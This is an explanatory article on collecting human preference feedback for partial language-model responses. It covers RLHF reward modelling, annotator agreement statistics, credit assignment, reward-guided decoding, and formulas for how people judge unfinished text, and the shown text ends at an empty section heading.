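# Human preference feedback on partial language-model responses

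## What is a partial response, and how is preference feedback collected?

Preference feedback is a person's choice of the better of two or more texts. Companies that build language models collect thousands of these choices and train the models to write more of what people choose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The texts are almost always complete responses, meaning everything the model wrote in answer to a prompt. Judgements about part of a response would give the training process more detail. Some researchers who build systems for scoring unfinished text doubt that people can easily make such judgements. Whether these researchers are right depends a good deal on what "part of a response" means.

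### Tokens and prefixes

A language model writes one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, the model behind Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one, the token joins the text, and the calculation starts again on a text one token longer. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is then a product with one factor per token:

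P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A prefix is the beginning of a response, up to some token. Each factor in the product depends on the prompt and the prefix generated so far. A 300-token response has 299 shorter prefixes, most of which end mid-sentence.

A model normally stops writing when it produces a special token that marks the end of the text. It also stops if it reaches a maximum length set by the developer, which can leave the response unfinished. Annotators do see unfinished responses, mostly by accident. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), 258 of 900 answers (28.7%) broke off at the limit, and the annotators labelled them in that state. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of how researchers test models for sycophancy (caving in to the user), four people labelled 48 responses, ten of which had broken off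 for the same reason.

### From a choice to a score

In the simplest version of the task, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses side by side and picks one. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Most people would readily choose it over the other, which mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff".

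Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie. Developers often discard the strength rating and keep only which response was preferred. When both responses are wrong, that label records only which one the annotator thought was less bad.

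*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, is the best-known account of the full procedure. About 40 contractors worked on the project. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise choices. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a second language model modified to read a prompt and a response and output a single number.

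The link between the number and the choices is an assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. During training, the penalty for each labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Training on thousands of pairs moves the scores towards an order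 that matches the annotators' choices. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, and that seems about right. It puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, and it doesn't distinguish an annotator who can't tell which response is better from one who finds them equally good.

In the last stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its original way of writing:

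R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training, ρ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues apply their version of the penalty at every token, but the reward model computes r, the human part of the signal, only once per response, after the last token. This kind of reward model is trained only on complete texts, and its output for a prefix is a separate problem.

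Early preference learning used fragments of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. They could choose a clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair from the data. The method worked with fragments because it gave each moment of behaviour its own reward and added up only the rewards within the clip. The usual reward model for text instead gives the whole response one score.

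Little of the data behind current models is public. Lambert says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Companies may have tried ways of collecting feedback that they haven't disclosed.

### Three different objects

Suppose the prompt is: "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" (The answer is 11:05.)

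A cut-off response is a prefix that an annotator sees without its ending. For example, an annotator might compare two responses to a question about when an 85-minute journey ends. One stops after "85 minutes is 1 hour and 25 minutes, so one hour after", and the other stops after "The journey takes a little under an hour and a half, which". Both, one or neither might go on to reach the correct answer, 11:05, so the annotator has to judge the openings as they stand or guess at the rest.

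Annotators can also compare two continuations of a shared prefix. Suppose both candidates begin "85 minutes is 1 hour and 25 minutes. One hour after 9:40 is 10:40." One continues "Another 25 minutes makes it 11:05" and the other "Another 25 minutes makes it 10:65". The annotator sees the shared beginning and both continuations, and the candidates differ only in the new text. Ziegler and colleagues collected choices of this kind. They took excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from books, had a model write four continuations of 24 tokens each, and asked people to pick the best, for instance the one with the most positive sentiment. A 24-token limit can fall mid-sentence, so a continuation can also be a cut-off text, and the annotator then does not see how it ends.

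An annotator who labels a span or a step first reads the finished response, including the "10:65". They therefore know how the response turns out, unlike an annotator who sees only a cut-off response. A span is a passage that the annotator marks, such as the characters "10:65". The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles both images and text, describes annotators who compare complete responses and also highlight problems inside them, such as invented facts, with a written explanation. A step is one unit of a worked solution, usually a line or a short paragraph. In the train example, the first two sentences would be labeled "correct" and the third "incorrect". Reward models that learn from such labels often use three values, which Lambert lists as −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and +1 for correct.

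These are easy to confuse, but results for one may not hold for another. People might be good at highlighting errors, such as the line where a proof goes wrong, and still have trouble comparing two openings.

### Agreement, with others and with oneself

Researchers usually test whether a labelling task is workable by giving the same items to more than one person. The raw share of matching labels can flatter the annotators, because two people who tossed coins would match half the time on a two-way choice. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Pₒ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement to expect by chance,

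κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

If two annotators agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of zero means they agree no more often than chance would predict, and a negative kappa means they agree less often than that.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45, assuming 50% chance agreement. It makes more sense to compare agreement on partial responses with figures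 like these, for complete responses, than with perfect agreement.

Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly every item gets the same label. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an AI system should use what it remembers about a person, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly 0. Someone who accepts everything would agree with the second annotator 99.5% of the time whatever the items were, so chance agreement equals observed agreement. The spread of labels therefore needs checking before anyone concludes from a low kappa that the annotators were confused.

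Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure based on disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels and rating scales, where a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5 (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*). Alpha can be low even when most ratings are close. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how similar two responses were in meaning. Two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other in 81.5% of comparisons, but alpha was only 0.329. This can happen when most ratings cluster on a few neighbouring values, because near misses are then likely by chance.

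All of these statistics usually measure agreement between people. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) uses the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's standard term for this, reproducibility, and separates it from stability, which is whether one person gives the same label twice, and accuracy, which is whether the label is right. Researchers usually check stability by having people label some items again after a delay. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 choices between complete responses three days later and favoured the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that some apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals being inconsistent in their own choices.

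An annotator can also be more consistent on one part of a task than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the task months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places both times but gave the segments different labels. One reader and three myths are weak evidence for a general claim, but the distinction matters when annotators mark passages, because they have to decide both where a problem is and what it is.

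Amidei proposes a test that needs no second session: checking whether someone's preferences form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The test is weak when choices are forced, since random answers avoid a circle in six cases out of eight.

Measuring accuracy requires an outside standard. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, for which the correct rating is clear, and reported the results separately from agreement and from repeat ratings. Most preferences have no such standard. Agreement is not a substitute because, as James points out, annotators can agree closely when their guidelines are biased or too simple. Two people might both prefer the tidier opening to the train problem, and prefer it again a week later, even if that opening leads to the invalid time 10:65.

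### The claim

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, wanted a reward model that could steer a language model as it writes by scoring possible next tokens. Such a model must score prefixes, the beginnings of responses. To get training data, they took existing pairs of complete responses, cut both responses in each pair at the same token, and assumed that the prefix from the preferred response was also preferred. They concede that, strictly speaking, "it is hard for human annotators to compare partial sequences" because the sequences are incomplete. They add that most preference datasets contain no preferences over partial sequences.

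The second half of the claim fits the standard procedure, which uses only whole responses. But it is poor evidence for the first half, because a team that trains its reward model on whole responses has no reason to pay for judgements of partial ones, even if those would be easy to make.

The first half of the sentence is a claim about people, and Rashid and colleagues support it with neither a citation nor an experiment. "Hard" could mean that annotators would disagree with one another or with their own earlier choices, or that they would agree but choose the response that turns out worse. It might only mean that they would want a way to mark pairs as impossible to compare, like the button Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors. Rashid and colleagues are also describing a comparison between the openings of two different responses. Their claim does not cover an annotator who chooses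 between "11:05" and "10:65" after the same two lines of working, or one who underlines "10:65" in a finished answer.

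## Why would anyone want feedback on part of a response?

When a person chooses between two complete responses, their choice doesn't show which sentences made the difference. Researchers call the problem of identifying those sentences credit assignment.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn on the hand. Response A's four sentences advise holding the burn under cool running water, taking off any rings, spreading butter on the burn and covering it loosely with cling film. Say these sentences are worth +1, +1, −3 and +1, because butter is bad for burns and the rest is good advice. Response B has four vague, harmless sentences, such as "Burns can be painful", worth +0.5 each. A totals 0 and B totals 2, so under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator prefers B 88% of the time. If B wins, training on that label makes everything in A less likely, including the advice about cool water, and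 makes "Burns can be painful" more likely.

Over many comparisons these mistakes tend to average out. Suppose the model writes many versions of A, each of the four sentences has a 50% chance of appearing in each version, and annotators compare every version with B. (A missing sentence counts as 0.) Versions with the butter would beat B about 4% of the time, and versions without it about 39%. After roughly 18 comparisons that gap would be twice its standard error, a common minimum for treating a difference as real. The good sentences take more comparisons to identify. Versions with the cool water would win 28% of the time and versions without it 16%, and that gap would take about 180 comparisons to reach the same threshold.

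An annotator who reads A and labels the third sentence "bad" supplies the most important fact with one label. The label doesn't show whether the sentence is worth −3 or −1, and it only helps if the annotator is right. Still, the calculation above makes averaging look more effective than it would be on real responses, because it reuses the same four sentences. Real responses seldom repeat a sentence word for word, and longer ones contain more sentences that could be to blame. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of accurately quoted proverbs and lines of verse. If these appear in a losing response, training can make their words less likely too.

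### How a final score reaches each token

RLHF usually relies on policy-gradient methods, which make each token of a sampled response a little more or less likely. The update is a sum over the tokens:

u = Σₜ cₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Moving the model's parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π makes token yₜ more likely. The number cₜ sets the size of the change, and a negative cₜ makes the token less likely. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) call cₜ the token's credit in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*.

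The simplest method gives every token the same credit, which is the score of the whole response minus a baseline. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the baseline is the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which only changes the scale.) If responses to the burn question average 2, every token of A gets a credit of −2.

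Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, adds a second network called a critic or value function. The critic estimates the value of each prefix, meaning the score that the response can be expected to reach if the model continues from there. The change in value over a sentence is an estimate of what the sentence contributed. Suppose the model's sentences are worth 0.5 on average, whatever came before. The expected total is then 2 before A begins, and a perfect critic would give these figures:

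| Sentence in A | Worth | Value before | Value after | Credit from change in value | Credit from final score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool water | +1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Take off rings | +1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Butter | −3 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −2 |
| Cling film | +1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −2 |

The critic needs no labels on sentences for this. It learns from the final scores of many responses.

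The credits in the last column also depend on chance. If the model had written an average sentence instead of the one about butter, A would have totalled 3.5, and the same advice about cool water would have received a credit of +1.5 instead of −2. A perfect critic would have given it +0.5 in both cases. When this chance variation, called the variance of the training signal, is high, the algorithm needs more responses to find out which way to adjust the model. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue for denser rewards, given at many points in the text, because a single reward at the end raises the variance and wastes samples. They train a reward model to score short segments using only whole-response labels.

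Real critics are imperfect, especially early in training, so PPO usually blends the critic's estimates with the final score. In Nikulkov (2026), *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, an ordinary critic took 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. Nikulkov trained a reward model to predict its own final score at every token, and used it as the critic from the start. The resulting language model was no better than a conventionally trained one. An AI judge preferred its responses in 33.7% of comparisons and the conventional model's in 34.3%. However, a version that needed no further critic training cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%.

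Finer scores can also make things worse, if each score is noisy. Li and colleagues put the trade-off in a formula. Divide a response into K segments and give each segment one score. The total error is then

error = Σₖ Σₜ (rₜ − rₖ)² + c²K

where rₜ is the true reward of token t, rₖ is the score of the segment it belongs to, and c² is the variance of the noise in each score. The first term shrinks as the segments get finer and the second one grows. Treat the four sentences of A as the units. A single score for all of them, equal to their average of 0, gives an error of 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 12, plus c². Four separate scores give 4c². Separate scores are therefore better only if c² is below 4. Li and colleagues report that token-level rewards often have a variance ten to a hundred times that of whole-response rewards, which is why they prefer segments. The same reasoning applies to human labels. If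 people's judgements of single sentences are erratic enough, a verdict on the whole response is the better signal.

### The argument that whole-response rewards suffice

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, argue that training can do without token-level rewards. They suppose that each token has some true reward that nobody knows, and that the score of a response is the sum of these rewards. Write R̄ₜ for the average score of complete responses that share the first t tokens. Their theorem is that the gradient of the expected score J equals

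∇J = E[ Σₜ R̄ₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Only scores of complete responses appear on the right-hand side.

The proof uses the fact that a token can't change the worth of the text before it. Every candidate for the last sentence of A follows the same three sentences, which total −1. A candidate worth +1 brings the response to 0, and a candidate worth 0 leaves it at −1, so the totals differ by as much as the candidates do. The shared −1 doesn't affect the average update. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, giving every token the same extra credit adds updates that cancel out on average.

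GRPO replaces the average R̄ₜ with the score of the one response it sampled. The credit of −2 on the cool water is therefore a very noisy estimate of the right quantity. The estimate is unbiased, so the noise would average out over enough responses.

The assumption about sums is weaker than it looks, because He and colleagues let a token's reward depend on everything before it. Any overall score can therefore be split this way, if necessary by assigning all of it to the last token. But the theorem does need an overall score that reflects everything important in the parts. If annotators overlook the butter, or the reward model never learns that butter is bad for burns, more sampling will reproduce the mistake. The theorem also does not cover how many human labels it takes to train a good reward model.

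He and colleagues recommend adding any detectable information about the parts, such as an error in a line of reasoning, to the overall score. On their account, a label on the butter sentence is useful because it corrects A's total, and the algorithm doesn't need to know where that sentence was. They suspect that this explains the gains other researchers have reported from fine-grained rewards, though they ran no experiments to check. They also expect PPO with a good critic to train more efficiently than GRPO, so they don't treat all unbiased methods as equal.

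Feedback on a whole sequence can be unbiased and still require far more data than feedback on each step. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study a learner that has n recorded sequences of H decisions each, with one label per sequence that equals the sum of the step rewards on average. They prove that, in the worst case, the learner falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to H²/√n, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. With a reward at every step, the shortfall would be smaller by a factor of H. Because the shortfall shrinks with the square root of n, making up the difference takes H² times as many sequences, which is 16 times as many for four decisions and 10,000 times as many for 100. Their guarantee for Bradley–Terry choices between two sequences depends on H in the same way.

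These are worst-case rates that ignore constants, so they don't predict how a particular language model will perform. If a sequence counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of sequences required can grow as 2ᴴ. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves a gap between the two kinds of feedback for learners that collect their own data, although the gap disappears under some conditions. All of these results assume accurate step rewards, and noisy human labels would reduce the advantage.

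### What happens in practice

Direct tests in preference training are still scarce. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, with PPO on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Their method swaps in alternative wordings of each sentence in a response and records how much the reward model's score changes. It uses these changes to split the response's score among its sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

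The new method beat ordinary RLHF in about 53% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini and lost in 36.5%, with the rest tied. With a different reward model as the judge, it won about 51% and lost 39.5%. This is a fair-sized advantage, but no people took part in the evaluation.

Chen and colleagues conclude that sentences are a safer unit than tokens, because training with token-level refinement alone was less stable at high learning rates. Their quality comparisons are mixed. GPT-4o-mini favoured the full method over a sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, but over a token-only version by only about 49% to 41.6%, so the token-only version seems to have done better. The other judge's results suggest the opposite. The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of asking people for more detail, since every sentence and token reward came from a reward model that scores whole responses.

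Singh and colleagues examined how much text a model must generate to estimate the value of partial solutions, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four completions (rollouts) from each prefix, and used the share of correct answers as the prefix's value. These rollouts made up 91% of all the text generated. A small model trained this way scored 1.5 percentage points higher than one trained with plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower when both methods could generate the same number of tokens. Estimating dense credit can therefore use up some of the efficiency it offers in theory. Human labels on steps or sentences would take annotators' time instead of tokens.

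### Guiding a response while the model writes it

Scores for unfinished text also let a reward model steer the choice of each token without further training the language model, which is the use Rashid and colleagues had in mind.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use a simple rule. At each position they take the k tokens that the language model considers most likely, and score each candidate v as

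s(v) = log π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + w · r(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, v)

The first term is the candidate token's log-probability. The second is the reward of the prefix with that token added, multiplied by a weight w. Suppose a response about burns so far ends with "then cover it with", and the model gives "butter" a probability of 0.5 and "cling" a probability of 0.3. The log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.20, so "butter" ranks higher without the reward. If the reward model scores the two prefixes −1 and +0.5, and w is 1.5, the totals are −2.19 and −0.45, so "cling" now ranks higher. An earlier method, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), similarly uses rewards to adjust the probabilities of the top k tokens.

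Khanov and colleagues tested the rule on a model with seven billion parameters, with k = 10 and w = 1.5. Its responses had an average reward 19.56% higher than when the model always chose its most likely token. The same reward model did both the steering and the scoring, so some increase was almost guaranteed. In a more independent check, GPT-4 rated the steered response as better or equal in 64.33% of cases. Larger weights made the text less coherent, and beyond a certain point they also lowered the average reward.

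The averaging argument of He and colleagues doesn't help with guided generation, because it concerns updates over many responses. Guided generation chooses each token for a single response, so an error in the prefix score directly affects the text. The reward model in *ARGS* was trained only on complete responses, and according to *GenARM* (2024) such models score prefixes inaccurately. The alternative is to complete the response for every candidate token and score the finished texts, which makes generation much slower.

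Guidance can also work on longer stretches of text. In best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve responses, a model writes N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) drop weak candidates partway through and generate several continuations of the strong ones. Their method won 55% of comparisons against ordinary best-of-N while using 6.3% of the computation. They scored partial responses with a language model trained directly on preference pairs, because they found that an ordinary reward model's scores for openings were only weakly related to its scores for the finished responses.

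## What is an annotator judging when the text stops early?

The opening of a response can be good because of what it already contains or because of where it is likely to lead. This distinction disappears once the response is finished. An annotator who compares two cut-off responses has to decide how much the missing endings count. Researchers have proposed three formulas for how people make such choices. They developed the formulas for robots and games, where people compare unfinished stretches of movement, but the same formulas can describe choices between unfinished texts.

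### Three formulas for "better so far"

Suppose each token of a response earns a reward, which may be negative or zero, and these rewards add up to the score of the finished response. Write p for a prefix of t tokens. Its partial return is the reward it has earned so far:

G(p) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ

An annotator who goes by partial return ignores everything that might follow. Another possibility is that the annotator adds F(p), the reward they expect from the rest of the response:

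V(p) = G(p) + F(p)

An annotator may be judging the value of the prefix, V(p), which is the reward earned so far plus the reward expected from the rest of the response, F(p). PPO's critic estimates only F(p), which equals V(p) when all the reward arrives at the end. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) calls V(p) the bootstrapped return. The annotator has to forecast F(p), and the forecast depends on who they imagine will continue the text and may be wrong. *SP3O* (2026), a method for learning from choices between segments of behaviour, also allows for people extrapolating past the end of what they see.

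Regret is the shortfall from the best score that was possible at the start. Write V* for the value when the best possible writer continues, and V*(x) for that value when there is only the prompt x:

regret(p) = V*(x) − V*(p)

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret as a model of how people choose. A prefix with no bad choices has zero regret.

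Any of the three can take the place of the score in the Bradley–Terry model (regret with a minus sign, because less is better). For two prefixes A and B of the same prompt, the chance of preferring A then depends on

regret(B) − regret(A) = [V*(x) − V*(B)] − [V*(x) − V*(A)] = V*(A) − V*(B)

When both partial responses answer the same prompt, the starting value V*(x) cancels, so regret and value predict the same choice probabilities, as long as both assume the best possible continuation. The starting value would matter if the prompts differed, because a poor opening to an easy question can have a higher value than a perfect opening to a hard one despite having more regret.

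For two complete responses to the same prompt, F is zero and all three formulas give the same ranking, so the standard procedure, which compares complete responses, does not require choosing a formula.

### Why partial return can predict a coin flip

A standard reward model gives one score after the last token. If that is the only reward, every unfinished prefix earns zero, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance of preferring either of two unfinished prefixes, however good or bad they are. If an annotator still prefers the same opening each time, or several annotators agree on it, and reward does arrive only at the end, the preference must rest on a guess about the ending.

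Christiano and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with Atari games in which points are rare. In some experiments, a program replaced the human annotator and rated two clips as equally good when neither contained any points. Such ties were fairly common but never a large majority. If text gets no reward until it is complete, every pair of prefixes would tie.

An annotator could reasonably give credit for a clear first sentence before the response is finished. Doing so changes the rewards, and preferences between complete responses can't settle whether it is right. Suppose a four-sentence response has a total score of 4. One annotator could give each sentence 1 point, and another could give all 4 points to the last sentence. They agree about the finished response, but after two sentences the partial return is 2 for the first annotator and 0 for the second. The value of the prefix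 is the same for both, because it is the expected total for the whole response, however they divide it. An instruction to judge only the visible text therefore needs a rule for how each part earns credit. A question about value needs to specify who or what will write the rest.

### A tidy mistake and a clumsy correct start

Suppose the prompt is to solve 3(x − 4) − 2(x − 5) = 7, for which the answer is x = 9. Two responses stop early:

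- Tidy: "Expand the brackets: 3x − 12 − 2x − 10 = 7. Now collect like terms:"
- Clumsy: "ok so 3x − 12, take away 2x, and minus times minus is plus, so + 10, all that is 7, so"

The tidy partial response has a sign error. It has −10 where it should have +10, and anyone who continues from it without noticing will get x = 29.

Suppose a finished response gets 4 points for the right answer and 1 for a neat layout. An expert continuing the tidy opening would correct its error and finish neatly, scoring 5. The same expert could score only 4 from the clumsy opening, because its layout is already messy. The model that wrote these openings is less careful. Suppose it reaches the right answer 10% of the time from the tidy opening and 80% of the time from the clumsy one. Its expected scores are then 0.1 × 4 + 1 = 1.4 from the tidy opening and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from the clumsy one.

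| What the annotator goes by | Tidy | Clumsy | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, all reward at the end | 0 | 0 | Either, 50% |
| Partial return, 1 point for neatness so far | 1 | 0 | Tidy, 73% |
| The same, minus 2 for a false line | −1 | 0 | Clumsy, 73% |
| Value if an expert continues | 5 | 4 | Tidy, 73% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 1 | Tidy, 73% |
| Value if the actual model continues | 1.4 | 3.2 | Clumsy, 86% |
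| The same, but the annotator misses the error | 4.2 | 3.2 | Tidy, 73% |

An annotator who picks the tidy opening might care about layout, be imagining an expert finishing the response, or have overlooked the minus sign. The recorded label is the same in each case. If a developer treats it as a prediction of how the current model will continue, training will favour an opening that this model completes incorrectly nine times out of ten.

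For that purpose, the relevant writer is the actual model. Developers can estimate the model's chances of success by having it finish the text many times, but an annotator has to guess them from experience. Imagining an expert is probably easier, but in text, unlike in other settings, a good enough writer can rescue almost any opening by adding "Correction: that should be +10". Unless the finished response loses points for containing a mistake, V* hardly falls when the mistake occurs, and small matters such as layout decide the comparison.

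### Separating goals from forecasts

Marklund and Van Roy wanted a way to learn people's goals even when those people's forecasts are wrong. In one example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly, and the robot loses a point for each move. Route A takes one move to the left edge of a grid, and route B takes two moves towards the treasure. Partial return is higher for A, at −1 against −2. Most people would choose B, but someone with the same goal who believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right would choose A.

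If a learning program assumes that people choose by regret and know how the grid works, it will conclude from a choice of A that the left edge is itself desirable. A program that uses the value formula can instead attribute the choice to a mistaken belief, because the formula has separate terms for reward and forecast. Similarly, a chess player may prefer a sequence of moves that captures a queen only because they expect it to lead to a win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula to represent choices that depend on both realised and anticipated rewards.

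Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works under two conditions. The person's preferences over complete futures must fit some reward function, and the person must compare fragments by imagining a single, consistent way in which events continue. If a pair of functions r and F then reproduces all the person's choices between fragments, r ranks complete futures correctly.

In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two artificial annotators had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls. The method recovered the goal from either annotator's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale. Learning was slower when the forecasts varied more from square to square, and faster when both fragments in a pair ended on the same square, because the forecasts then cancelled out.

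This remedy isn't available for cut-off responses. In a grid, the state is only the robot's position, so two different routes can end in the same state. The state of a response is all of its text so far, so two different prefixes are never in the same state. And if reward arrives only at the end, r is zero throughout both prefixes, so the choice between them reflects only the annotator's forecast. To find out what the annotator wants, a developer would also need judgements of finished responses.

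### Clips of one or two seconds

The partial-return formula became standard through Christiano and colleagues' work on clips of robots and games. Their written instructions fit the formula closely. Contractors had to pick the clip in which better things happened and "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". They were not supposed to favor a clip because its game character had more lives left or had reached a later level.

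The instructions also listed what counted as good in each task, such as a robot moving to the right or a player shooting enemy ships. For the games, contractors had to play for five minutes before they started. The researchers thus told contractors how to credit behaviour along the way. An annotator comparing two half-finished essays would need a similar list.

Christiano and colleagues found that their reward model learned much more per comparison from longer clips, but much less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range. On the robotics tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Even clips of one or two seconds could be too short.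 In the game Qbert, training on human choices never produced a player that could finish the first level, possibly because the clips were confusing.

Choosing where to cut a response involves a similar trade-off. An annotator has to read the prompt and understand the approach before judging anything, and this takes about as long for ten words as for fifty. The best length for text could be very different from the best length for robot clips, though, because a proof can go wrong at a single symbol, while one second of a robot walking looks much like the next.

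It is unclear how closely the contractors followed the instruction to ignore the future. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, before the overtaking itself, which suggests that they counted anticipated rewards. This helped so much that the resulting player did better than one trained on the game's real score. Marklund and Van Roy cite the robotics results as a sign that people count anticipated rewards, because the learned reward function gave more reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. Those results are a weaker example, because Christiano and colleagues observed this in runs with 1,400 simulated labels, and the simulated annotator counted only the reward inside each clip.

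### Which formula fits people's choices?

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants judged the driving of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Coins were worth $1 and roadblocks cost $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip.

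Participants first learned these rules and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short route segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers and everyone who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

Knox and colleagues scored the formulas with the logarithmic penalty used in reward-model training. Guessing 50% every time gives an average penalty of 0.69, while partial return got 0.62 and regret got 0.57. These penalties correspond to giving the person's actual answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 57% respectively (as a geometric mean). Regret describes people's choices better than partial return does, but it leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

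A second analysis shows more directly that people consider what could happen after a segment ends. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more between start and end, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

When the researchers used the human choices to learn a reward function, both the partial return and regret formulas led to near-optimal driving if there were plenty of data. With small samples, regret succeeded more often, even though the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help partial return. They did so because without those pairs, partial return led to worse driving than random moves.

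The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best course of action. Knox and colleagues made their grid-world task hard enough that participants often couldn't, and regret still fitted their preferences better than partial return did. The researchers expect the assumption to hold less well where people have less expertise. Judging a half-finished proof in an unfamiliar field would be one such case.

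### Training with the wrong formula

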